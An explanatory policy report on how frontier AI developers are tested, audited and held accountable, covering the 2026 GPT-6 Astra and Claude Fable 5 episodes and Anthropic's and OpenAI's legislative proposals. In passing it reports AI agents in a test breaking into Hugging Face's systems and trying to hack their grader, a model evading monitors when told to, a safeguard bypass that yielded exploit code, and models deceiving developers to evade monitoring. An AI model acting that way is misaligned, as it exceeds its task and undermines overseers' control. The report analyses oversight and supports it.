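# What leading AI developers say about accountability, testing and standards

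## What developers are asked to answer for

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small group of companies develops them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, the best known in the United States. Customers use the models to write software, do research and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The same abilities can help a criminal break into a hospital network, and a model working on its own can do damage nobody asked for. Governments, customers and researchers therefore ask who examines a model before its release and who answers for it when something goes wrong. For most of the short history of these models, developers did most of the examination themselves, under their own rules.

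Laws and proposals define frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them (counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations), by the company's revenue or spending, or by what the model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses capability because it bears more directly on risk than computing or money does. It counts any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

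### From training to release, and afterwards

GPT-6 Astra is an example of the usual path because OpenAI published accounts of it at several points up to and including its release on 3 September 2026.

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused certain training runs for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it hardened its infrastructure, after AI agents running one of its cybersecurity tests compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The paused runs included some of Astra's, although Astra had no part in the incident. OpenAI held back some larger runs until late August. The company itself decided to pause the runs and to restart them.

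Meanwhile Astra had become more capable than its predecessors. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, the company's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding how to respond. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI committed to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

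By then, OpenAI was already using Astra internally. It encrypted copies of the model, had automated monitors alert staff who could stop a task, and required new versions to pass an alignment test (a check on whether the model stays within its instructions) before employees could use them as coding agents. Outsiders have difficulty examining models at this stage. As Brundage and colleagues point out, testing only public products reveals nothing about systems that a developer keeps for itself, and these systems can still do harm.

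Testers also measure a model's capabilities, usually with its protective filters switched off, to find out the most it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model got a full score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from flaws that became known only after the model's training data ended. It also had Astra attack a real browser, supervised by experts who gave no hints. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release.

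Two outside organisations tested Astra at this stage. Irregular, a security company, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's scores on two tests of biological knowledge were the highest yet recorded by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. But OpenAI itself decided on the "Critical" rating, which was higher than Irregular's results alone would have supported.

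Safeguard tests check whether someone can still get dangerous help when a model's protections are on. Four private firms tried to bypass Astra's safeguards. They had more access than customers get, including feedback on which layer had blocked a request, but found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. SecureBio reported that the protected model refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor.

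OpenAI staff then wrote an internal report on the safeguards, a Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI published a system card, which describes a model's tests, capabilities and limits. The card discloses some unfavorable results, including that Astra could evade the company's monitors in some tests when instructed to try. But it only summarizes the safeguards report, and OpenAI revised the card several times in the following weeks, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test.

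Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, better illustrates what can happen after release. Researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards and got it to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that much weaker models could write the same code. The company still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

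The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department and has since become CAISSI, had examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, reports that CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also says that developers and governments had no agreed way to say how serious a bypass of such safeguards was. It has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

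### Evaluation, audit, standard, liability

Much of the argument over accountability goes astray because people use these words for one another.

An evaluation measures what a model can do or how well a safeguard holds. Irregular's 86 solved challenges, for example, came from an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues also use the word for assessments of the organisation that runs the model. They reserve "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing a company used in training.

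An audit asks whether the company did what it said. Did OpenAI really stop the internal work that fell short of its new controls in August? No test of Astra could settle that. An auditor would need logs, records of decisions and interviews with staff. Some proposals ask only for a procedural audit, in which an outsider checks whether the company followed its own stated process. A technical assessment goes further: the outsider examines the models and safeguards themselves and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company can pass a procedural audit with a poor process, so long as it follows it. (An attestation, the developer's own formal statement that it has met a requirement, involves no outsider at all.)

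Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company's claims and practices, with access to confidential material. They grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the top level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They think the best current practice reaches only the first level and that the upper two are not yet feasible. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they know the practical obstacles well and stand to gain if auditing grows.

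A test or audit is only as demanding as the standard it applies. OpenAI asked Astra to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function, as a harmless stand-in for skills that could help someone design a pathogen. The model scored 0.40, where 1 would be perfect prediction, below OpenAI's provisional warning line of 0.60. OpenAI chose that line after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that it was difficult to set. If the company had chosen 0.35, the same score would have triggered a warning. Whoever sets the line therefore has at least as much influence over the outcome as whoever runs the test.

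Liability determines who pays after harm occurs. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and nobody has settled what that means for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a credible audit could help a company that builds on a frontier model show in advance that it is taking reasonable care, and could give insurers the data they need. Some insurers now exclude AI-related harm entirely. A liability shield protects a company from lawsuits over specified harms if it meets set conditions. If those conditions are only that the company publish a framework and follow it, an injured person may lose a claim without anyone having judged whether the framework was any good.

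### Five questions for every case

At present, developers test their own models and choose which outsiders may also test them. Even governments may need the developer's permission. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before.

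The developers disagree most sharply about who may stop a release. For Astra, OpenAI's leadership had that power. The June export controls show that a government can also act, but in that case it did so three days after the launch and with a tool designed for trade. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic favours an agency with power to block a model, OpenAI wants a central testing body but does not address a veto, Google would have developers certify their own models to a new industry-funded body, and Meta rejects review before release.

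A government laboratory that tests models does not check the developer's conduct. Anthropic has partly addressed this gap internally. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. A risk report covers the danger that remains from all of a developer's models after safeguards are taken into account.

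Developers are usually asked to publish system cards and risk reports. Several proposals also ask them to give notice of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over the model. Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, since a full description of a defence helps an attacker. But secrecy can also hide a weak defence, which is the main argument for letting auditors see what the public cannot.

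The cost of harm may fall on the developer, the business that built a product on its model, an insurer or the injured person. Companies have generally said more about testing than about who pays.

### Promises and a veto, 2023 to 2025

Developers' first commitments were voluntary. In July 2023, seven US companies accepted eight commitments negotiated by President Biden's administration and set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on capabilities and limits. The reporting promise covered only significant public releases, not models kept inside the company. The commitments were to last until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect. PBS (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard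 agreements*, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

Developers then began to write safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, requiring stricter safeguards once a model reached a given capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that all three frameworks named threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, set capability thresholds, and described measures to take as a model approached those thresholds.

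At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen organisations, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, made this approach an international promise. They agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below them. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, calls for input from governments on the thresholds "as appropriate" but leaves each company to set its own and to judge whether it has crossed them. There was already reason to doubt such promises. Four developers had agreed at an earlier summit to open their models to British testers before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*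 cited an April 2024 report that three of them had yet to do so.

Anthropic (2026) credits its framework with forcing the company to build better safeguards and encouraging rivals to adopt similar policies, but says the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that it was high. It also concluded that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest safeguards. In February 2026 it therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and turned some of its plans into nonbinding public goals. The account is candid, and it also shows that a developer can weaken a voluntary commitment it finds impractical.

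California came close to a binding rule much earlier. In August 2024, the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered very large models and would have imposed a form of liability on developers to prevent "critical harms" such as major cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Developers would also have had to be able to shut down models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen them.

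The developers disagreed about the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules belonged at the federal level. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and told the governor that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, supported it. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported it.

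Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it selected models by their cost and computing power, though smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting. He still supported regulation in principle, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that relies on disclosure.

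### Main dates of 2026

- 24 February: Anthropic replaces its 2023 framework.
- 2 June: The White House issues an executive order on advanced AI and security.
- 12 to 30 June: US export controls take Claude Fable 5 off the market.
- Summer: Agents in an OpenAI test compromise Hugging Face's systems.
- 3 September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rates "Critical" for cyber capability.
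- September: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*; the White House accord dates from the same month.

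## Anthropic's proposal for a government power to block releases

On 10 June 2026, the day after Claude Fable 5 came out, Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and to let the government block dangerous ones (Quartz, 2026). Two days later, the government restricted Fable 5. This was the first time it had ordered an AI company to limit access to a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The government used export controls, whereas the power Anthropic wanted would have gone beyond existing law.

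Anthropic had previously asked for much less, supporting disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, turned out to be extremely good at finding software vulnerabilities. He now compares frontier models to aircraft, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. He wants an equivalent for AI of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which deals with unsafe aircraft.

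### Which companies and which dangers

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for companies that meet two conditions. The company must develop models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and it must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules would not cover a university with one very large model, or a rich company that only builds products on other developers' models. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic accepts that developers may learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, and suggests that a threshold based on capability might then make sense.

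Five companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) currently qualify, according to *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Huxiu objects that the rules would protect these five, because a sixth company would have to assemble a safety team, hire evaluators and set up a reporting system as soon as it qualified. Anthropic already has much of this, since its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for risk reports and outside reviewers.

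The argument about cost is not very convincing, because a company that spends a billion dollars a year on research can afford an evaluator, and smaller companies would be exempt. But Anthropic is asking Congress to impose on its rivals roughly what it has already chosen to do itself. By Huxiu's figures, it had also just overtaken OpenAI in business subscriptions, with 41% of the market to OpenAI's 39.5%. These are reasons to check the proposal's details for provisions that suit Anthropic.

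The rules would address four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, developers losing control of their models, and the use of AI to automate research. Automated research is included because it could accelerate or amplify the other three. Anthropic chose these risks because they could plausibly cause severe, hard-to-reverse harm in the near term. As Huxiu points out, the proposal does not cover job losses, deepfakes or discriminatory algorithms. Anthropic has a separate paper on jobs and would leave child safety and consumer protection to the states.

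### What a company would have to publish

Each company would write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it evaluates the four risks and names the officer responsible for carrying out the framework. The company would certify to the agency each year that it had complied, and it could face civil penalties for a material misrepresentation. The certificate would only be the company's own attestation that it had followed standards it chose itself.

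A company would have to produce a system card when it released a model for general access that was materially more capable in one of the four areas than any it had deployed before. It would also have to produce one if it released a model of similar ability with materially weaker safeguards.

The company would publish a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic says a member of the public should be able to follow most of the reasoning in the report and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who had seen everything the company knew. The company could remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it would have to note what kind of information it had removed.

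A company would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, counted from when it discovered the incident or had good reason to believe that one had occurred. Anthropic lists four kinds:

- someone steals a model's weights or maliciously alters them;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

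This list may be too narrow. The break-in at Hugging Face by agents in an OpenAI test is a borderline case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats the episode as a warning of catastrophe, but notes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The agents tried to hack the program that graded them, so the incident might count under the list's last heading. But OpenAI could have replied that this was not deception, or that it did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. It could therefore have had an arguable case for not reporting the event that most alarmed Anthropic's chief executive.

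### The outside evaluator

Anthropic does not want governments to rely on companies' assessments of themselves. Within six months of the law's passage, each company would have to begin regularly engaging at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and system cards, and to the company's most capable models. The company would also have to give "reasonable responses" to the evaluator's questions about the models, the safeguards and the likelihood of a catastrophe.

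The evaluator would then publish a review of the risk report. It would assess whether the report contained enough information, whether the analysis was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether the company had judged the level of risk correctly. The evaluator could not reveal confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Otherwise it would generally be free to publish what it liked, including complaints about how the company had behaved during the review, so a company that restricted access or ignored questions would risk public criticism.

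The proposal does not expressly give the evaluator the right to read internal logs or interview staff it chooses, both of which an audit of the company's conduct would require.

Developers would also have an incentive to hire the most lenient evaluators, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". It proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Evaluators would then gain little by being lenient, because they would be rated poorly and developers could not choose them for the most important reviews. Anthropic also suggests licensing evaluators, paying them from a common industry fund, and requiring their staff to wait before working for a developer.

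The remedy's weakness is that it is optional. Anthropic firmly recommends a duty to hire an evaluator, but says only that agencies "could" rate evaluators and assign them at random.

### When the government could act

Anthropic recommends penalties for false statements, fines for skipping evaluations and protection for whistleblowers under any version of the law. It lists the power to "block or deter" releases separately, among approaches that lawmakers could combine as they saw fit, and says they could begin with less strict measures. The company's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which shares its title with Amodei's essay, is more definite, saying that the government "should have the legal authority" to do this.

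An agency would review the system cards, risk reports and outside evaluations, and look for any of four violations:

1. The company has not completed and published the documents and evaluations that the law requires.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The company's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards working.

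If the agency found a violation, it could seek a fine, or a ban on deploying further models until the company had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek restrictions on a model that customers were already using.

Anthropic suggests several limits on this power. The agency might have to sue and persuade a court, with a faster procedure or a temporary order if a catastrophe were imminent. It might be allowed to act only on the four violations, not on its own view of the risk (Anthropic calls this "cabined discretion"). It should also hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers should be able to challenge its decisions quickly in court.

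### How strong a veto is this?

With all these limits, the power to block releases is weak. Suppose a developer reports that its new model poses little cyber risk, and the evaluator it hired agrees. A government laboratory then tests the model and finds that it can break into power companies' control systems. The agency could not go to court based on that result. It would instead have to find fault with the process, for example by showing that the evaluator lacked expertise or had too little time.

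If a government body did the evaluating, which Anthropic describes as the ideal, the government's own finding would count as the fourth violation, and the agency could act on it. As long as companies hired their own evaluators, the government could object directly to a model's danger only after the developer or its evaluator had acknowledged it. The rules against evaluator shopping are therefore central to the proposal.

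The power is also weaker because Anthropic's text does not make each release wait for a finished outside review, whereas aviation regulators certify a new type of airliner before it may carry passengers. The evaluator reviews the latest six-monthly risk report, and the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed". Unless a violation from an earlier model had already led to a ban, a company could release a new model before the agency had acted on it. Amodei's essay describes blocking the "release" of models, which suggests a stricter system than the one in the framework.

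Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that the power may not cover internal deployment. Companies must provide a system card only when they release a model for general access, and a ban on "deployment" could easily mean only deployment to customers. But the proposal uses the phrase "internal deployment" elsewhere, requires risk reports to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than public ones, and gives evaluators access to the most capable models, so a court could decide that the power covers internal models too. Even then, a company could use a new model internally for months before its next report was due, and in that time the model might have done much of the automated research that Anthropic counts among its four risks. Lawmakers could fix both problems by naming internal use in the remedies and requiring a report when it begins.

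Anthropic has a serious reason for wanting limits on this power, since an agency that could block any model it considered dangerous might use the threat to punish a company for its politics or reward a competitor. The concern also relates to Anthropic's own experience. Huxiu recounts that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance and lethal weapons, and that the government responded by banning it across federal agencies and labelling it a national security risk, until the company won in court.

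But a weak legal power does not remove the danger of arbitrary action if officials can use other means. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes this argument in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, using the Fable 5 case. He says the government could already take a model down, and did so in an improvised way that hurt relations with allies and the reputation of American technology. He would let officials stop a model first and have the company challenge the decision quickly in court. That seems a better way to guard against abuse, at least for irreversible harms. Equal treatment and fast judicial review both protect a company from a hostile agency while still allowing the agency to act on its own evidence.

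### The draft bill of October

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told Politico the bill represented the proposals in the framework. The bill is therefore the best evidence of which options Anthropic would choose when writing a law, and it chose cautious options on blocking releases.

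Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that these thresholds match California's laws. The earlier framework had no such figures in its list of violations and mentioned imminence only as a reason for courts to act faster.

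Huxiu remarks that no publicly known AI incident has reached the thresholds. This doesn't count much against the bill, because the bill concerns harm that a model might do, and a regulator should act before 50 people die. The requirement that harm be imminent is a bigger obstacle, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might be dangerous for months without anyone being able to show that an attack was near.

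The procedure was also demanding. The Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court in Washington, separate from any findings by the evaluator. Shakeel Hashim points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, observed that the bill did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

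The bill also let evaluators certify themselves and gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. Anthropic had described this same danger in June. Its bill required evaluators to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, but that helps only if they are competent and willing to look for such risks.

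Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the bill as a first translation of the framework for a few congressional offices. He said courts should apply a meaningful standard to such a substantial power, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to emergency powers in workplace safety and chemical regulation. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the statement, replied that under the workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the company, and that the harm from a frontier model might be permanent. Cimino conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

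The bill would have barred any other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Read literally, that would have ruled out a repeat of the Fable 5 episode, though Cimino insisted that export controls and other national security powers would remain. The mention of internal use shows that the drafters considered it, which partly answers Greenblatt. Hashim praises the bill's provisions on security, containment failures and automated research. But he thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns, and the choice of options makes his view hard to dismiss.

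### Evaluators inside the company

Between the framework and the leak, Amodei had proposed a much closer form of inspection. In his September essay, he argues for more caution because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident showed what a determined group of agents might do. Most of the essay concerns the pace of progress, but its first proposal would change how outsiders test models and check companies.

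Amodei wants each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He names METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, as a possible example. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei asked governments to require its rivals to do the same.

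Embedded evaluators could fill several gaps in the June proposal. They could notice a risky model while only employees were using it, without waiting for a six-monthly report. They could check whether a promised pause had happened. And since they would report incidents themselves, the public would depend less on how a company interprets the definition of an incident.

Embedded evaluators would still have no power to stop anything. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors have the backing of a public authority. An evaluator invited by the company can warn people, but the company decides how to respond. The arrangement would be much stronger if the government could block releases and treated an embedded evaluator's findings as grounds to act.

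In the essay, Amodei also calls for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards. In June, Anthropic had left each developer to choose the standards in its own safety framework. Shared standards would make results easier to compare and stop a company from gaining an advantage by setting lower standards than its competitors. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

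In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection applies more to common standards than to embedded evaluators, who would give outsiders a better view of Anthropic itself. If the leading companies wrote the standards, they could choose requirements that all of them already met, so a public body would need the final say.

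The October bill contained none of this. Cimino explained that the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. By 30 November the company was ready to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation, and reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The timing was also political, as *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) noted that the Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January.

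### State laws and lawsuits

Anthropic said in June that Congress should not preempt state laws unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, it said, the federal regime should displace only state rules on the functions it had taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks or licensing evaluators. Anthropic also said states should keep their authority if the wording was ambiguous.

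Here too the October bill departed from the framework. According to Hashim, it would have displaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which Anthropic had supported, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would not have displaced child safety laws. A federal law without licensing for evaluators or any power to set standards is hard to describe as stronger than the strongest measures in the framework. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a law that displaces state rules should at least allow federal ones to evolve. Cimino admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

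Amodei was firmer in his November essay, writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Anthropic has been more consistent on liability. The framework rejects any safe harbour, so a company that complied with federal rules would get no immunity from state-law claims, and courts would not presume that it had behaved properly. Cimino said that the October bill preserved liability under state common law, and Amodei repeated in November that compliance alone should not protect a company. But he wants liability to depend on fault, so someone injured with the help of a model would have to show that its developer had failed to take reasonable care. A critical review by an outside evaluator could become important evidence in such a case, which gives companies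 another reason to prefer an undemanding evaluator.

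## OpenAI's proposal for compulsory testing without a veto

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint dated 2 June, OpenAI asked Congress for a law requiring the government to test the most capable models before public release. The developer would then decide whether to release them. Eight days later, Anthropic asked for a power to block releases. The two companies agree on much else, including published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but they differ on who does the testing and what can happen after a bad result.

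### The test before release

OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, a permanent institution with proper funding. Under the proposal, CAISI could hire quickly at competitive pay, use classified computers and call on government experts in cyberattacks and biological weapons. Once CAISI had enough skill and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release.

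CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains in the product customers would get. It would then recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and decide for itself whether to deploy the model, because CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". Minor updates would not need a new test, and the law would set how much a model must change before it needs one.

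The law would also set a deadline for CAISI's evaluation. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the deadline were 30 days and four companies submitted models in the same fortnight. If CAISI had the staff to finish only two evaluations in time, the other two models could be released without any government findings once their 30 days were up.

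A deadline is useful because an underfunded or hostile agency could otherwise block a model by never finishing the test. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release. The developer would still be guaranteed an answer by a fixed date. Lawmakers would also need to pause the deadline when the developer caused the delay, for example by taking two weeks to give testers the access they had asked for.

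### Audits, assessments and government purchases

Each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check that it had complied with the law. The auditor would review the company's internal controls and governance, and whether it had followed its own safety framework. The audit would be largely procedural, and Khan points out that it would not test whether the company's public reports were complete or its redactions justified. She would have companies file unredacted versions of the reports with a regulator.

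OpenAI also proposes that organisations certified by CAISI carry out separate technical assessments. The assessors would periodically examine the security of a company's models, its internal monitoring, and the powerful models that only its employees use. They would also check the company's measurements of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Their findings would go to CAISI, which would use them to advise policymakers.

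These assessments address a weakness in Anthropic's June framework, under which a company could use a new model internally for months before its next risk report. Their benefit would depend on how often they took place, which OpenAI does not specify.

Khan questions whether private firms should do this work. The government uses private assessors to check cloud services because there are too many for officials to check themselves. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could assess them directly, without being paid by the companies they examine. She accepts that the workload may grow as companies produce more models. CAISI would also need the same scarce experts to meet its release deadlines, so a government-only system could lead to more missed deadlines.

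Finally, federal agencies could run frontier systems on government computers only if the systems had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. They also could not buy products that relied on unevaluated models for sensitive work. Khan considers this one of the more enforceable proposals because the government controls its own purchasing and needs no new authority.

The ban would give developers a reason to help CAISI finish evaluations on time, since a model released after a missed deadline might be shut out of government contracts. But it would apply only to models that had not been through an evaluation, so an agency could still buy a model that CAISI had evaluated and found dangerous.

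### Why the developer would keep the decision

OpenAI does not make its whole case against a veto in one place. Its documents and its executives' public statements suggest an argument with four premises:

1. The government does not yet have the expertise to decide which models are safe to release.
2. Delaying a useful model does harm.
3. No single institution should be the gatekeeper.
4. A developer that ignores a warning will still have to answer for the consequences.

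The claim about expertise is reasonable for now. OpenAI urges Congress to build up CAISI's skills first and add new duties gradually. But OpenAI would also postpone compulsory testing until CAISI was competent, and by then a lack of expertise would no longer be a reason to deny it a veto. OpenAI wants CAISI to be able to take on new responsibilities later, but does not say that these could include blocking releases.

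A veto would add delay only for models that did badly in testing, because OpenAI has already accepted a wait for the tests themselves. Delay can still do harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in 2025 that badly designed rules could slow the United States in its race with China (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). Chris Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the people who defend power grids and other critical systems need the best models before attackers get them. Trusted defenders could use models that had been vetoed while the public waited.

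The worry about a gatekeeper is partly about mistakes and partly about politics. OpenAI wants companies to be free to share models with other evaluators before or during CAISI's review, so that the government's test is not the only one. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, supported the plan because he thought testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified methods, would keep the process from becoming a licensing system. But a body with the power to stop a release could also consult several evaluators.

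OpenAI's own principles make its position harder to defend. It writes that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules and safeguards. Yet the blueprint only asks developers to implement "appropriate" safeguards and to explain why they have managed the remaining risk appropriately. OpenAI could reply that governments normally let businesses make decisions within the rules, but that works when the rules say what is unacceptable, which these requirements do not.

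### A disputed finding

The premise about accountability matters most when CAISI and the developer disagree. Suppose CAISI finds that a new model, with its safeguards on, can guide an untrained person through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. It recommends strengthening the filters and limiting access to vetted researchers. The developer replies that the test participants were unusually skilled and that a real novice would fail in the laboratory. The developer then publishes the finding with its reply and releases the model to everyone.

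CAISI could take no further action. The yearly auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, and the company would have done so if the framework let senior staff weigh conflicting evidence. A regulator might argue that the safeguards were not appropriate, but the blueprint includes no test for appropriateness and no penalty. When the blueprint came out, Shakeel Hashim wrote that it was unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggested that a model was too dangerous to release.

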